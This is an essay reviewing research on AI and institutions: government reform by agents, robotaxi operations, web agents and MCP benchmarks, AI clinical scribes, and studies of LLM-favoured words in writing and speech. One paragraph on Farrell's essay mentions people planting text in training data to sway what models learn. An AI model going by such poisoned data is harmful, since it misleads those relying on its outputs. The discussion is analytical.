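Cheap programming could change that calculation for governments as well as firms. In Every's *After automation* (2026), Sahil Lavingia, a software entrepreneur who now works on the IRS's computer systems, argues that institutions have only ever changed in a crisis, because reform meant thousands of hours of paperwork and a fight through a dozen layers of management. His example is the Individual Master File, the database of Americans' tax records, which dates from 1962 and runs on millions of lines of code that fewer and fewer programmers can read. Replacing it was too much work for any human team. Now, he writes, "One person and their agents can metabolize an entire bureaucracy", and every institution can be refounded.

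The programming part of this is plausible, since so much of the job is reading old code and old regulations. But a new Master File would still have to apply every phase-out that the old one does, because IRS programmers can't repeal them. If the project succeeds, it could even become an example for Weizenbaum of a new computer again saving an institution from having to simplify its rules. Lavingia and Weizenbaum agree that computers remove a limit on how much work an institution can do, but they disagree about what the people in charge will do with the extra capacity.

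Stanford HAI's *How AI is Helping States Cut Through Decades of Red Tape* (2026) describes a test of part of the forecast, in which an AI system searched 500 million words of statutes from all 50 states for duties to write official reports. California had five times as many such duties in 2025 as in 2000, and about 30 percent of its recurring reports may never have been written. Reading all of Maryland's reports could take 14 weeks, a week longer than its legislature sits. New York law still requires a report on action against "subversive" teachers, as part of a measure that the Supreme Court struck down in 1967.

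The growth came in the decades when word processors and databases made reports easier to produce, just as phase-outs came with tax software. The counts can't show that one caused the other. That would require comparing states or agencies that computerized at different times.

In the project, the AI found the reporting duties, and people then had to decide which ones to keep. These decisions mattered, since one report took 3,500 staff hours and more than $870,000 to produce, while others took a few hours and attracted thousands of readers. Maryland's agencies named 20 percent of their reports as candidates for abolition or merging. San Francisco passed legislation that streamlined over a third of its reporting duties. New York's governor ordered a similar review in July 2026, which is too recent to have shown much. California is turning paper reports into online dashboards where it can, which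 keeps the duty and changes only the format.

Henry Farrell and a co-author raise a political objection to Lavingia's forecast in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as a "social technology", like markets and bureaucracies, because all of these reduce a complicated society to summaries that people can act on, such as prices and census categories. Some people gain from what these summaries leave out. In nineteenth-century Chicago, for example, grain dealers sorted wheat into a few grades. This made trade much easier, but it also let the owners of grain elevators mix good wheat into poor wheat until the blend just qualified for a higher grade, at the expense of the farmers who had sold them the wheat.

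One essay objects that replacing officials with AI treats government as a machine for carrying out orders from the top, when much of an official's work is choosing between conflicting goals. During the Second World War, America's War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and there is no formula for how many trucks are worth how many refrigerators. The essay also doubts that language models reason reliably, a weaker argument because the models keep improving. However good they become, they may set out the options more clearly, but people who want different things will still disagree.

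### When paperwork stops being a barrier

In *The Government Doesn't Have the Roofing Permit AI*, an essay that grew out of work with a county in Oregon, Ivan Bercovich argues that governments use complicated procedures to hold down demand. Charging high prices for a permit would look bad, so offices make the application difficult instead, and fewer people apply. Because AI assistants remove that difficulty, he expects many more applications and records requests, and he expects that a county without its own AI will not keep up.

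Firm counts of AI-written applications are scarce, partly because offices seldom record whether a person or a program wrote what they receive. One of the clearest official statements came from the US National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research. In July 2025 it announced that it would accept no more than six applications a year from any lead researcher. Previously, the effort of writing applications had kept the number down. The agency said that AI tools had enabled researchers to submit more than 40 in a single round, though it added that few people exceeded six a year.

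A jump in the number of comments or complaints is poor evidence that language models caused it, because simpler programs can also produce one. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission invited the public to comment on its plan to repeal the rules that made internet providers treat all traffic equally. It received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million with a simple program.

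Bercovich also thinks officials will lose their reason to make procedures complicated, since AI assistants can easily handle long forms, but the tax record suggests otherwise. Software made long tax returns painless decades ago, and the instructions kept growing because people don't complain about the length of a form they don't have to read. The comparison isn't exact, because the law decides who must file a tax return, whereas anyone can ask for public records as often as they like. Offices flooded with requests have a stronger motive to act than Congress did, but they may well choose limits, fees or identity checks over shorter forms.

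### Can institutions survive it?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), the law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue that courts, universities and the press work because people in them build up expertise, make decisions openly and answer to one another. They argue that AI weakens expertise, cuts short the process of deciding and isolates people from each other, and they call current AI systems "a death sentence for civic institutions".

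They argue from how AI works that the damage must follow, but they don't say when it should appear. The tax system lost some of the openness they value when ordinary software hid the rules, long before language models. Taxpayers understand the rules less than they might, but the system still collects its money. This is only one case, and a tax office depends less on open argument than a court does, but it suggests that institutions can lose something important and still survive for a long time.

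Farrell's essay is more cautious and describes an effect that is easier to look for. China's leaders have long judged provincial officials by statistics such as economic growth, and the officials have learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders turn to reports written by a language model, ambitious officials will have an incentive to fill their documents with whatever makes the model describe them favourably. They would then be writing for a machine, much as they already produce numbers for a statistical bureau. Farrell gives no example of this in government yet, but notes that people elsewhere are already trying to influence what models learn by planting text in their training data.

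## Observation of AI on roads, on websites and in clinics

Driverless taxis, programs that operate websites and software that drafts doctors' notes are already in daily use, while the idea that officials will write reports to please language models is still mostly a prediction. These technologies arrived among people who already had settled ways of walking, shopping and seeing patients. Companies, regulators and researchers publish many counts, such as rides, completed tasks and minutes saved, which describe what happens but are weak evidence of why. Doctors who write notes faster after their clinic buys software, for example, might have become faster anyway. Testing this requires a comparison with similar doctors who did not get the software. Of the three settings, only clinics have had randomized trials.

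### Driverless taxis

In March 2018 an experimental self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road near Phoenix. That August the Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher whose venture fund had invested in the self-driving company Drive.ai, as saying that the industry tells people, "Please be lawful and please be considerate." He told The Verge he thought many cars could cope with someone on a pogo stick in a crosswalk, but that bouncing down the middle of a highway would be really dangerous. Instead of building AI to solve the pogo stick problem, he said, companies should work with the government to ask people to behave. Ng had made a related argument in Wired while he led AI research at the Chinese company Baidu, under a headline saying that self-driving cars wouldn't work until roads and attitudes changed. The blog post *Rodney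 Brooks on Pedestrian Interaction, Andrew Ng on Infrastructure* points out that the press read more road-building into the essay than Ng had put there.

In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was appalled by the idea that everybody else would have to retrain before self-driving cars could end road deaths. He recalled that companies had promised cars that would end those deaths while fitting into existing streets. If a government could change behaviour by asking, he replied, it could ask people to stop driving drunk and save thousands of lives without any new cars. He expected companies to confine the cars to certain areas before the public would accept poor safety from them, much as airports put glass walls between passengers and driverless trains.

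But in replies to readers under his post, Brooks wrote that cities would have to change and people would have to adapt, and that this would take decades. He and Ng therefore both expected people to adapt to some extent. They disagreed about how fast this could happen and whether a company should ask for it.

#### Where the cars run

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest American robotaxi service. By March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, twice as many as a year earlier, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. In September it began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). The next month it started adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San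 Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

The size of Waymo's fleet varies widely by city. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars around San Francisco, more than 500 in Phoenix and a little over 50 in Houston. All of them share the streets with ordinary traffic. In some places they also use freeways, though Waymo stopped freeway driving in May 2026 and did not resume it until the end of July.

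Before Waymo opens its service in a city, it drives its cars around to record the lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights. The cars later compare what their sensors pick up with this stored map. Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026* reports that Waymo can go from mapping to paid rides in a few months, though it takes much longer where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis. Autor had such a map in mind when he compared Google's car to a train on invisible tracks. This is an unusual kind of environmental control, because the company prepares a description of the street without changing the street itself.

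When a car stops because it cannot work out what to do, a remote worker can also advise it, for example on whether a lane is blocked. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses the figures that Waymo must give California's regulator. Between July and September 2026 there were 161,824 of these stops in the state, or about 1,760 a day. There was one for every 206 miles and about four for every hundred rides. The rate per mile was the same as in the previous quarter, so the cars don't appear to need less help than before. Langlois expected rigid machines to need flexible people around them, and the remote workers fill that role from an office, where passengers don't see them.

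Governments have built some roads for automated vehicles. Michigan opened a pilot stretch of about three miles on Interstate 94 in 2024, with sensors along the roadside, and China chose 20 pilot areas that year for a scheme that connects cars to roadside equipment. Waymo's robotaxi service does not depend on such equipment. Pedestrian law has moved away from Ng's request. Since 2023 California police have been allowed to ticket jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision, and New York City legalized jaywalking in 2024. Robotaxis did not prompt either change, but lawmakers evidently saw no need to restrict pedestrians for the cars' sake.

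#### Who bears the cost

Most of the change has been in the machines, and investors have paid for it. Waymo raised $16 billion in early 2026 alone. A few specialists have adapted, such as the firefighters and police officers who learn how to move a stalled car. Waymo's cars also burden other road users in a less obvious way, because they drove 47.9 percent of their California miles that summer without a passenger, up from 41.1 percent in the spring.

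The remote workers could be temporary, as the Postal Service's encoding clerks mostly were. Two quarters with the same rate of stops are too few to tell, especially since the company was expanding into new territory, where its cars might need more help.

Hubbard also reports 201 collisions, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. This doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers, because the regulator counts any contact, however slight, and human drivers rarely report small bumps. Neither collision rates nor ride counts can show whether pedestrians have changed their behavior. Some may have become warier around the cars, and others bolder because it is less risky to step in front of a car that reliably stops. To find out, a researcher would have to watch people cross similar streets with and without robotaxis.

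### Agents on websites

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking a series of actions. Suppose an employee asks one to order a tablet from the company's online catalogue. The agent can use the page made for people:

1. A browser opens the page and sends the model a picture of it, or a numbered list of its buttons, links and text boxes taken from the page's code. *WebFovea* (2026) treats these as the two main designs.
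2. The model chooses one action, such as clicking at a certain point on the picture or typing "tablet" into box 14.
3. The browser carries out the action and sends back the changed page.
4. The model chooses again, until the order is finished or it gives up.

The owner of the site doesn't have to do anything and may not know that the visitor was a program.

The agent can instead call an interface made for machines, usually called an API. It sends a request in a fixed format and gets back data with no layout, pictures or menus. Each service has its own API, so in 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, as a common way to connect models to them. A service that uses MCP sends the agent a list of "tools", each with a name, a plain-language description and the inputs it requires. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the service runs it and returns the result.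 According to Jesus and Morrison in *Introducing the Agent Readiness score. Is your site agent-ready?*, MCP is attractive because a company can build one server that any compatible agent can use.

The file llms.txt is a short text at a fixed address on a website. It summarizes the site and lists its most important pages, so that a model doesn't have to work through the code of every page. An agent can read the file but can't place an order with it.

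#### How well agents use pages made for people

Published success rates for AI agents on websites range from 8 to 93 percent, mostly because the tests differ so much. For *WebArena-Pro*, Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues (2026) built 20 web applications modelled on services like Slack, Airbnb and Google Flights and wrote 300 tasks for them, such as writing a page that summarizes a support ticket and names the person handling it. An attempt counted only if it met every item on the task's checklist. The best two agents, running on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3 percent. Earlier that year, *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) found that agents from Anthropic and OpenAI finished between 67 and 93 percent of tasks, depending on the type of site. OpenAI's did worst on housing sites, and Anthropic's did best on chat.

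Live websites are harder. *WebRetriever* (2026) tested agents on 800 of them, and the agents completed an average of 21.1 percent of basic navigation tasks, or 29.2 percent when they also had written instructions for the site. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, at 45.2 percent, but it was over a year old by then, so newer models would probably do better.

The lowest success rate comes from *CAP* (2026), whose tasks run across several sites. The best agent fully completed 8 percent of them, and human volunteers completed 10 percent. The volunteers' low rate shows that the tasks were very hard, so the agent's score doesn't prove that agents can't use the web.

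Some sites also block agents. *Back to Basics* (2026), which tested agents on the live web, had to drop 43 tasks because the Cambridge Dictionary site showed a bot check on nearly every visit. The cost formula assumed that a mismatch ends with someone adapting, but a site's owner can also block the machine. A publisher that earns its money from advertising has a reason to do this, since a program doesn't look at the ads.

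#### The same tasks done three ways

Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, compare the two routes most directly. They gave agents 729 office tasks on three business systems. The agents used the web pages, ready-made MCP tools, or code they wrote to call the systems' APIs. Each cell shows the share of tasks completed and the average cost of running the model per task.

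| Model | Web pages | Ready-made MCP tools | Own code calling the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.9%, $3.97 | 39.2%, $0.58 | 78.7%, $1.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2%, $3.29 | 32.9%, $0.51 | 72.7%, $0.56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4%, $0.43 | 38.8%, $0.23 | 73.5%, $0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.9%, $0.69 | 37.1%, $0.11 | 77.5%, $0.09 |

The page made for people worked about as well as the API but cost two to eight times as much, because the model had to process a new view of the page at every step. The MCP tools did badly because many tasks needed tools that nobody had built. Asked to order an iPad Pro, the agent found it in the catalogue but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket. Replacing the narrow tools with a single general one closed almost all of the gap, so the protocol itself was not at fault.

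Pages still have one advantage because they already cover nearly everything a user can do. Letting an administrator act as another user, one of the tasks, takes two clicks on the page, but the agents writing their own code never managed it. Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, the maker of one of the three systems, advise software companies to make everything on the page available through the API too.

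#### Who has built for agents

The official MCP registry listed 9,652 entries in May 2026, according to Digital Applied's *MCP Adoption Statistics 2026* (2026), and 64,935 servers by 15 November, according to *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which is updated monthly. The two counts may use slightly different methods, but the growth is very large. The software for building and using MCP connections had about 656 million downloads in the 30 days to mid-November. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users because automated systems download the same package repeatedly.

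Big public sites have been slower. Jesus and Morrison of Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic, scanned businesses, publishers and platforms among the 200,000 most visited domains. Fewer than 15 sites had either of the two standard notices that list a site's machine interfaces for agents. One of these notices was still a draft proposal, so some sites may well have had an interface without announcing it.

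Far more sites have an llms.txt file, but programs rarely request it. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) found text at the llms.txt address on 11.72 percent of the sites it sampled. Linehan's *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (2026) puts the figure at 28 percent among customers of the marketing-software company Ahrefs, who are more technical than most site owners. Of these customers' files, 97 percent received no requests in May 2026. AI programs never requested the file from a site that didn't have one, which suggests they don't look for it unless something points them there.

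Most owners did almost nothing to get the file. Common Crawl traced about two thirds of the files to plug-ins and site builders, and the site builder Wix alone produced 41 percent. Google's John Mueller called llms.txt a "temporary crutch" for coding tools, and the request logs so far are consistent with that. Interfaces that can carry out a task are more likely to last because they are cheaper to use, which matters most to companies that run the same task thousands of times a day. But the savings go to whoever runs the agent and pays for the model's time, while the site's owner pays to build the interface. An owner may therefore leave agents to struggle with the page, as the insurer in the invented example left its customers to struggle with the codes.

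### Scribes in clinics

From 2011 the US government paid doctors and hospitals to adopt electronic records. To qualify, they had to enter items such as smoking status and blood pressure in set fields. Doctors also had to type their notes, and some practices hired human scribes to do it. Doctors often spend two hours on paperwork for each hour with patients, according to Paul Lukac, chief AI officer at UCLA Health, quoted in the trade magazine 24x7.

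An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient, transcribes it and drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Older dictation software only typed out what a doctor deliberately said to it. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, digresses about a grandchild's soccer game, and brings up shortness of breath five minutes later. The scribe puts the two symptoms together and leaves out the soccer game. It connects the conversation to a database, and neither had to change much. According to *Beyond human ears*, over 7,000 physicians at one large health system used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits within 14 months.

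#### What the trials found

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 UCLA physicians in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX scribe, use the Nabla scribe, or carry on as usual. After two months, Nabla's users had cut the time they spent writing each note by 9.5 percent relative to the control group. DAX's users cut it by 1.7 percent, which is too little to distinguish from chance.

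The Nabla group's time fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds, a drop of 41 seconds. The control group's time also fell, by 18 seconds, so only about 23 seconds of the drop were due to Nabla. A hospital that gave everyone the software and compared times before and after would have credited it with all 41 seconds.

Physicians used the scribes in only about 30 percent of visits. If all of Nabla's saving came from those visits, it would be roughly 30 percent per visit. *Real-World Evidence Synthesis of Digital Scribes Using Ambient Listening* describes a small uncontrolled study that found a similar saving, 28.8 percent, among 19 heavy users. Reported savings are larger in more artificial settings. In the staged visits of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, scribes cut documentation time by 69 percent.

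Another randomized trial, by Majid Afshar and colleagues, gave the scribe to all 66 of its practitioners in two states but started them at randomly assigned times, so that those still waiting served as the comparison. The scribe saved practitioners about 22 minutes a day on notes, with a plausible range of 10 to 33 minutes. They also reported less exhaustion, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. Doctors given a scribe in the UCLA trial reported similar improvements, but participants in both trials knew when they had one, which may have influenced their answers.

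The largest study, published in 2026, followed 8,581 clinicians at five academic health systems. It compared changes in working time between the 1,809 who adopted an AI scribe and the rest, but did not assign scribes at random. Adopters saved 16 minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled appointments, according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. *The AI Scribe Reality Check* (Pennic, 2026) reports that they saw about half a patient more a week. The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds* called the results "underwhelming".

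The comparison removes any trend that affected both groups equally, but people who volunteer for new software may differ from those who don't. The visits for which a doctor uses the software may also differ from the doctor's other visits. In *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes took 72.6 seconds less when doctors used a scribe, after adjusting for the patient's condition. If doctors chose the scribe for visits that were easier to write up in ways the hospital's data didn't capture, the scribe didn't cause all of that saving.

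#### Errors and the fields that remain

An AI scribe can leave out details, attribute a remark to the wrong person or invent something nobody said. In the UCLA trial, physicians rated how often they saw clinically significant inaccuracies at 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale, which corresponds to "occasionally". The researchers recorded one mild harm to a patient. These are only the errors that doctors noticed, and doctors who sign drafts without reading them closely will miss more. Counting the rest would require comparing the notes with the recordings.

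The doctors changed how they work far more for the electronic record than for the AI scribe. For years they spent their evenings typing, while the government paid much of the cost of the computers. Their employers pay for the scribe. Doctors still have to adjust a little, for instance by saying their examination findings aloud so the software can pick them up, and patients have to accept that a microphone is on.

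The typing has lasted about fifteen years and looks temporary, but the fields look likely to stay because hospitals bill insurers by diagnostic codes and researchers use them to search the records. In Afshar's trial, the codes became more accurate when the scribe drafted the notes, so hospitals have little reason to give up either the codes or the scribe.

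## Text and speech data since ChatGPT

Scientists, journalists and marketers, like doctors, use language models to write or polish their prose. The models favour certain words, and researchers can count those words in large collections of text. A high count has two possible causes. Writers may paste in what the model wrote, which makes the model an intermediary between their own English and the English an editor expects. Or they may have absorbed the model's words and now use them unaided. People themselves have changed only in the second case, but researchers can't distinguish the two by counting words in written text.

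### Counting excess words

The best-known method adapts how epidemiologists estimated COVID deaths, by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) extends each word's trend from before ChatGPT and measures how far later use rose above it.

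Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026) use the word "these" as an example in *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing*. If the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, 33 percent of biomedical abstracts would have contained the word in December 2025, but 50 percent did. At least 17 percent of abstracts therefore seem to contain "these" because of an LLM.

The true share must be higher, because AI surely also edited some of the 33 abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. The 17 extra ones come from the 67 that would otherwise have lacked it, and 17 out of 67 is 25 percent. If authors used AI equally often for both kinds of abstract, at least a quarter of all abstracts went through a model. Even that assumes that AI puts "these" into every text it edits. Without this assumption, the formula is

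AI share = (observed − expected) ÷ (rate in AI-edited texts − expected)

Suppose only 60 percent of AI-edited abstracts contain "these". The share would then be 17 ÷ (60 − 33), or 63 percent.

Researchers cannot directly observe how often AI-edited texts use particular words, because they don't know which texts are AI-edited. Holzwarth and her colleagues therefore count abstracts that contain at least one word from a long list, chosen so that nearly every recent abstract contains one of the words but many older ones do not. Close to 100 percent of AI-edited abstracts must then contain a listed word, so the minimum estimate of AI use comes close to the true share. In simulated collections of papers with a known share of AI use, the method recovered that share to within two percentage points.

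Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford directly estimate the share of AI writing in published papers. They have a model write or revise texts, measure how often each word appears, and find the mixture of human and AI writing that best fits the papers. The weakness of this method is that the estimate depends on which model and instructions the researchers choose. Holzwarth and her colleagues point out that it gave Liang's team an estimate of 18 percent and another team 35 percent for the same computer science abstracts from early 2024.

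### How many texts AI has touched

Kobak and colleagues searched 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024. In 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as expected. That year, 454 words exceeded their expected frequency by an unusually large margin, compared with 190 at the pandemic's peak in 2021. The 2021 words were nearly all about the pandemic's subject matter, such as "respiratory", while the 2024 words were nearly all stylistic, such as "showcasing", and a new research topic would not explain their sudden rise. Two thirds of the style words were verbs.

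By late 2024 Liang's team, using more than a million papers, estimated that AI had modified up to 22 percent of computer science papers. The team also attributed to AI roughly 18 percent of the text in consumers' financial complaints and up to 24 percent in corporate press releases. These estimates are now out of date, as are the first ones for biomedicine.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 490,000 English web pages through a program that detects AI writing. The program flagged only about 1 percent of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so it seems to wrongly flag little human writing.

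| Study | Texts | Period | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts | 2024 | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Abstracts of open-access biomedical papers | 2024 | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | The same kind of abstracts | December 2025 | 68% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | The main text of these papers | December 2025 | 89% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
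| Bestvater and colleagues | English web pages published since ChatGPT | July 2026 | Over a third |

One polished paragraph is enough for a paper to count towards the 89 percent, so the figure does not mean that AI wrote 89 percent of the words. In passages of equal length, the share was 68 percent for discussion sections and 32 percent for methods sections. It also varied by country, from 28 percent of papers in 2025 whose first author worked in the United Kingdom to 85 percent of those from South Korea. British authors may use AI less, but they may also be better at noticing and removing the words it overuses.

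*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) reports an objection by Topaz and Bahl that changes in vocabulary are not a calibrated measure of AI use. A simulation only partly answers it, since it can't show whether human writing would have followed the projected straight line. Holzwarth and her colleagues accept that the line becomes less reliable each year after 2022. The method overestimates AI editing if people start using AI's words on their own, and underestimates it if they avoid those words. They think both effects are small compared with direct editing. Surveys give this some support. In one from mid-2025, over 70 percent of the researchers who responded said they used AI for help with writing.

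### News in 34 languages

Most of this work concerns scientific English, which many authors write as a second language. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) studies news, where writers mostly use a language they know very well. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences per language from 2020 and 2021, gave a small version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the first half of each sentence, and compared its endings with the journalists' own. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists used it in 16.

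Juzek then tracked the 20 words that the model overused most in each language. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became 15.1 percent more common on average, while comparison words that the model and journalists used equally often became 4.5 percent less common. The overused words became more common in 26 languages, by as much as 89 percent in Romanian and 71 percent in German, and by 25.5 percent in English.

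They fell in the other eight languages, including Japanese, by 30 percent, and Korean, by 22 percent. So Korean scientists writing in English show more signs of AI than almost anyone, while Korean news shows none by this measure. That would make sense if people mostly use AI to write in a language they find hard. It could also be an accident of the data, because the collection's mix of news sites changes from year to year and it doesn't record which site a sentence came from. Juzek also found that in ten languages with longer records, many of these words were already rising slightly before 2022. He suggests that AI strengthened existing tendencies.

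The model overused words with the same meanings in many of the 34 languages, including verbs for "emphasize" in 24 and nouns for "importance" in 20. It may therefore be nudging journalists who write in Polish and Portuguese toward similar word choices, but Juzek adds that this doesn't mean the languages are becoming more alike overall.

### Why models favour these words

A model trained only to predict the next word would use "delve" about as often as the people whose writing it learned from. But companies train their chatbots further, often by asking people to compare answers, then adjusting the model to produce more of what they prefer. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward think this is a plausible source of the overused words. Raters who work quickly may take an elaborate word as a sign of good writing, which would teach the model to use more such words.

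If so, the models are weakening the signal they learned from, because an elaborate word is little evidence of a writer's care once anyone can produce it without effort. The explanation remains circumstantial because companies keep most of their training data private, but it fits two later findings. Juzek's comparison of models found that Anthropic's Claude Haiku largely shared the GPT models' word preferences, while Google's Gemini shared them much less. Differences in each company's training explain this more easily than the web text that all the models learn from. OpenAI's GPT-5 also favors "delve" much less than its predecessors did.

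### Changes in speech

Speech is a better place than text to look for changes in people themselves, because nobody can paste ChatGPT's words into a conversation. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared more than 30,000 machine-learning conference papers with 1,000 talks from such conferences. Words like "significant" became more common in both, but the talks are weaker evidence than conversation because speakers often prepare them from a written text.

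Hiromu Yakura, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, had a personal reason to study this, since English is his second language and, as he said in an interview published by Worldcrunch, he had caught himself saying "delve". His team found that words typical of AI text had become more common in 360,445 academic talks on YouTube, but these talks had the same problem as the conference talks. For the revised version of July 2026, the team collected podcasts from January 2017 to April 2026. They kept 824,634 English episodes in which at least two people took turns talking and which a program trained on human judgments rated as spontaneous.

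They also transcribed every episode with the same software, because a change in software could look like a change in how people talk. YouTube's own transcripts, for example, show an abrupt increase in "um" around May 2020, probably because YouTube changed its transcription program.

#### The comparison words

To find the words that ChatGPT favours, the researchers had GPT models polish texts written before its release and noted which words became more frequent. "Delve" came out at or near the top. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they built what economists call a synthetic control. They combined ordinary words that the models neither favour nor avoid, weighting them so that the mixture's frequency tracked that of "delve" before November 2022. They left out close synonyms because if speakers replace "explore" with "delve", "explore" becomes rarer and the comparison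 exaggerates the change.

Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than the mixture predicted, with a plausible range of 22 to 63 percent. The increase was about 31 percent in business and education podcasts and 9 percent in a sample of all kinds, while in sports podcasts the word appeared slightly less often than predicted. Of the 36 words the models favour most, 28 became more common (13 clearly) and 8 became less common (2 clearly).

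Earlier trends don't explain this well. The researchers repeated the analysis with each of 28 earlier months as a hypothetical release date for ChatGPT, and use of the favoured words did not accelerate at any of those dates.

A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) by Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek, found similar results in 22.1 million words of unscripted science and technology podcasts, roughly 2,500 hours at ordinary speaking speed. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent trend.

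Some of the rise may still come from AI-written text that people read aloud. Yakura's team judged whether an episode was spontaneous from about ten minutes in the middle, but counted a word if it occurred anywhere in the episode, and episodes averaged about 54 minutes. A host can read out an introduction written with ChatGPT, such as "Today we delve into", and then talk freely. Leaving out the first few minutes of each episode would show how much scripted introductions contribute to the rise.

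#### The experiment

Yakura's team also ran an experiment to test whether people pick up words from a chatbot. The researchers recruited 496 native English speakers online to play a picture game. A chatbot described a picture, and the player identified it and then described it aloud. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random for each player.

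While playing, people used the chatbot's word in 61 percent of cases and the alternative in 17 percent. After three minutes of arithmetic and pattern puzzles, they described nine new pictures without a chatbot, and still used the chatbot's word in 58 percent of cases and the alternative in 23 percent. When asked at the end to choose between the two, they picked the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

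Because the assignment was random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. But people copy each other's words in conversation about as much, so the effect isn't specific to AI. The unusual part is that hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few models. The experiment makes the podcast result more believable, but it ran for one short session with words everyone already knew, so it can't show that people keep a chatbot's words for months.

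The cost formula can't explain this copying, since the chatbot would have coped equally well with "cup", but plain imitation can.

### Have people become more alike?

These are all shifts in language, and showing that language has also become less varied requires separate evidence. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of variety in over 880,000 texts. The 21 to 50 percent fall in variance cited in the opening section applies only to texts that a model has polished or rewritten. It does not mean that writing overall has lost that much variety, because many texts never go through a model.

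Suppose AI halves the variance among the texts it rewrites, and people run a third of all texts through it. If the rewritten texts have the same average as the others, overall variance falls by only a sixth. If rewriting also moves their average, the gap between the two groups adds variance, and overall variance could rise.

The same team did examine changes over time in Reddit stories, news, academic papers and other writing. According to Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), variability dropped sharply when ChatGPT arrived, and complexity then kept falling where people used AI more. AI is more likely to have caused the continued fall than the sudden drop. Pew's program found signs of AI in under 2 percent of .com pages in early 2023, and Holzwarth and colleagues found them in about 9 percent of that year's biomedical abstracts. So little AI text could hardly have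 caused a sharp drop so soon, unless people adopted AI much faster in the kinds of writing that Sourati's team studied.

The team also tested how a loss of variety affects what can be inferred about a writer. People filled in questionnaires about their personal traits and provided writing samples. The researchers could infer those traits less accurately from the samples after a model had edited them.

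#### Forty-four years of one conference

Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers published from 1982 to 2026 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. The long record shows what was already changing before ChatGPT. Average word length barely moved for 38 years, then began to climb in 2021 or 2022, two or three years before the first papers whose authors could have used ChatGPT appeared in 2024.

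So something else started the change. CHI replaced its page limit with a word limit in 2021, and the number of papers nearly tripled between 2022 and 2026, which brought in many new authors. But the change then sped up. On a standard reading-ease scale, where lower means harder, the typical paper's score fell 4.0 points between 2020 and 2023 and 9.7 points in the next three years. Kosch and his colleagues conclude that AI accelerated an existing drift.

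They found that vocabulary became 19 percent more varied, measured by how far a text runs before its words start to repeat, and they count this as evidence against the idea that AI makes writing uniform. But the measure covers variety only within each paper, so it would also rise if every author adopted the same larger vocabulary and the papers became more alike.

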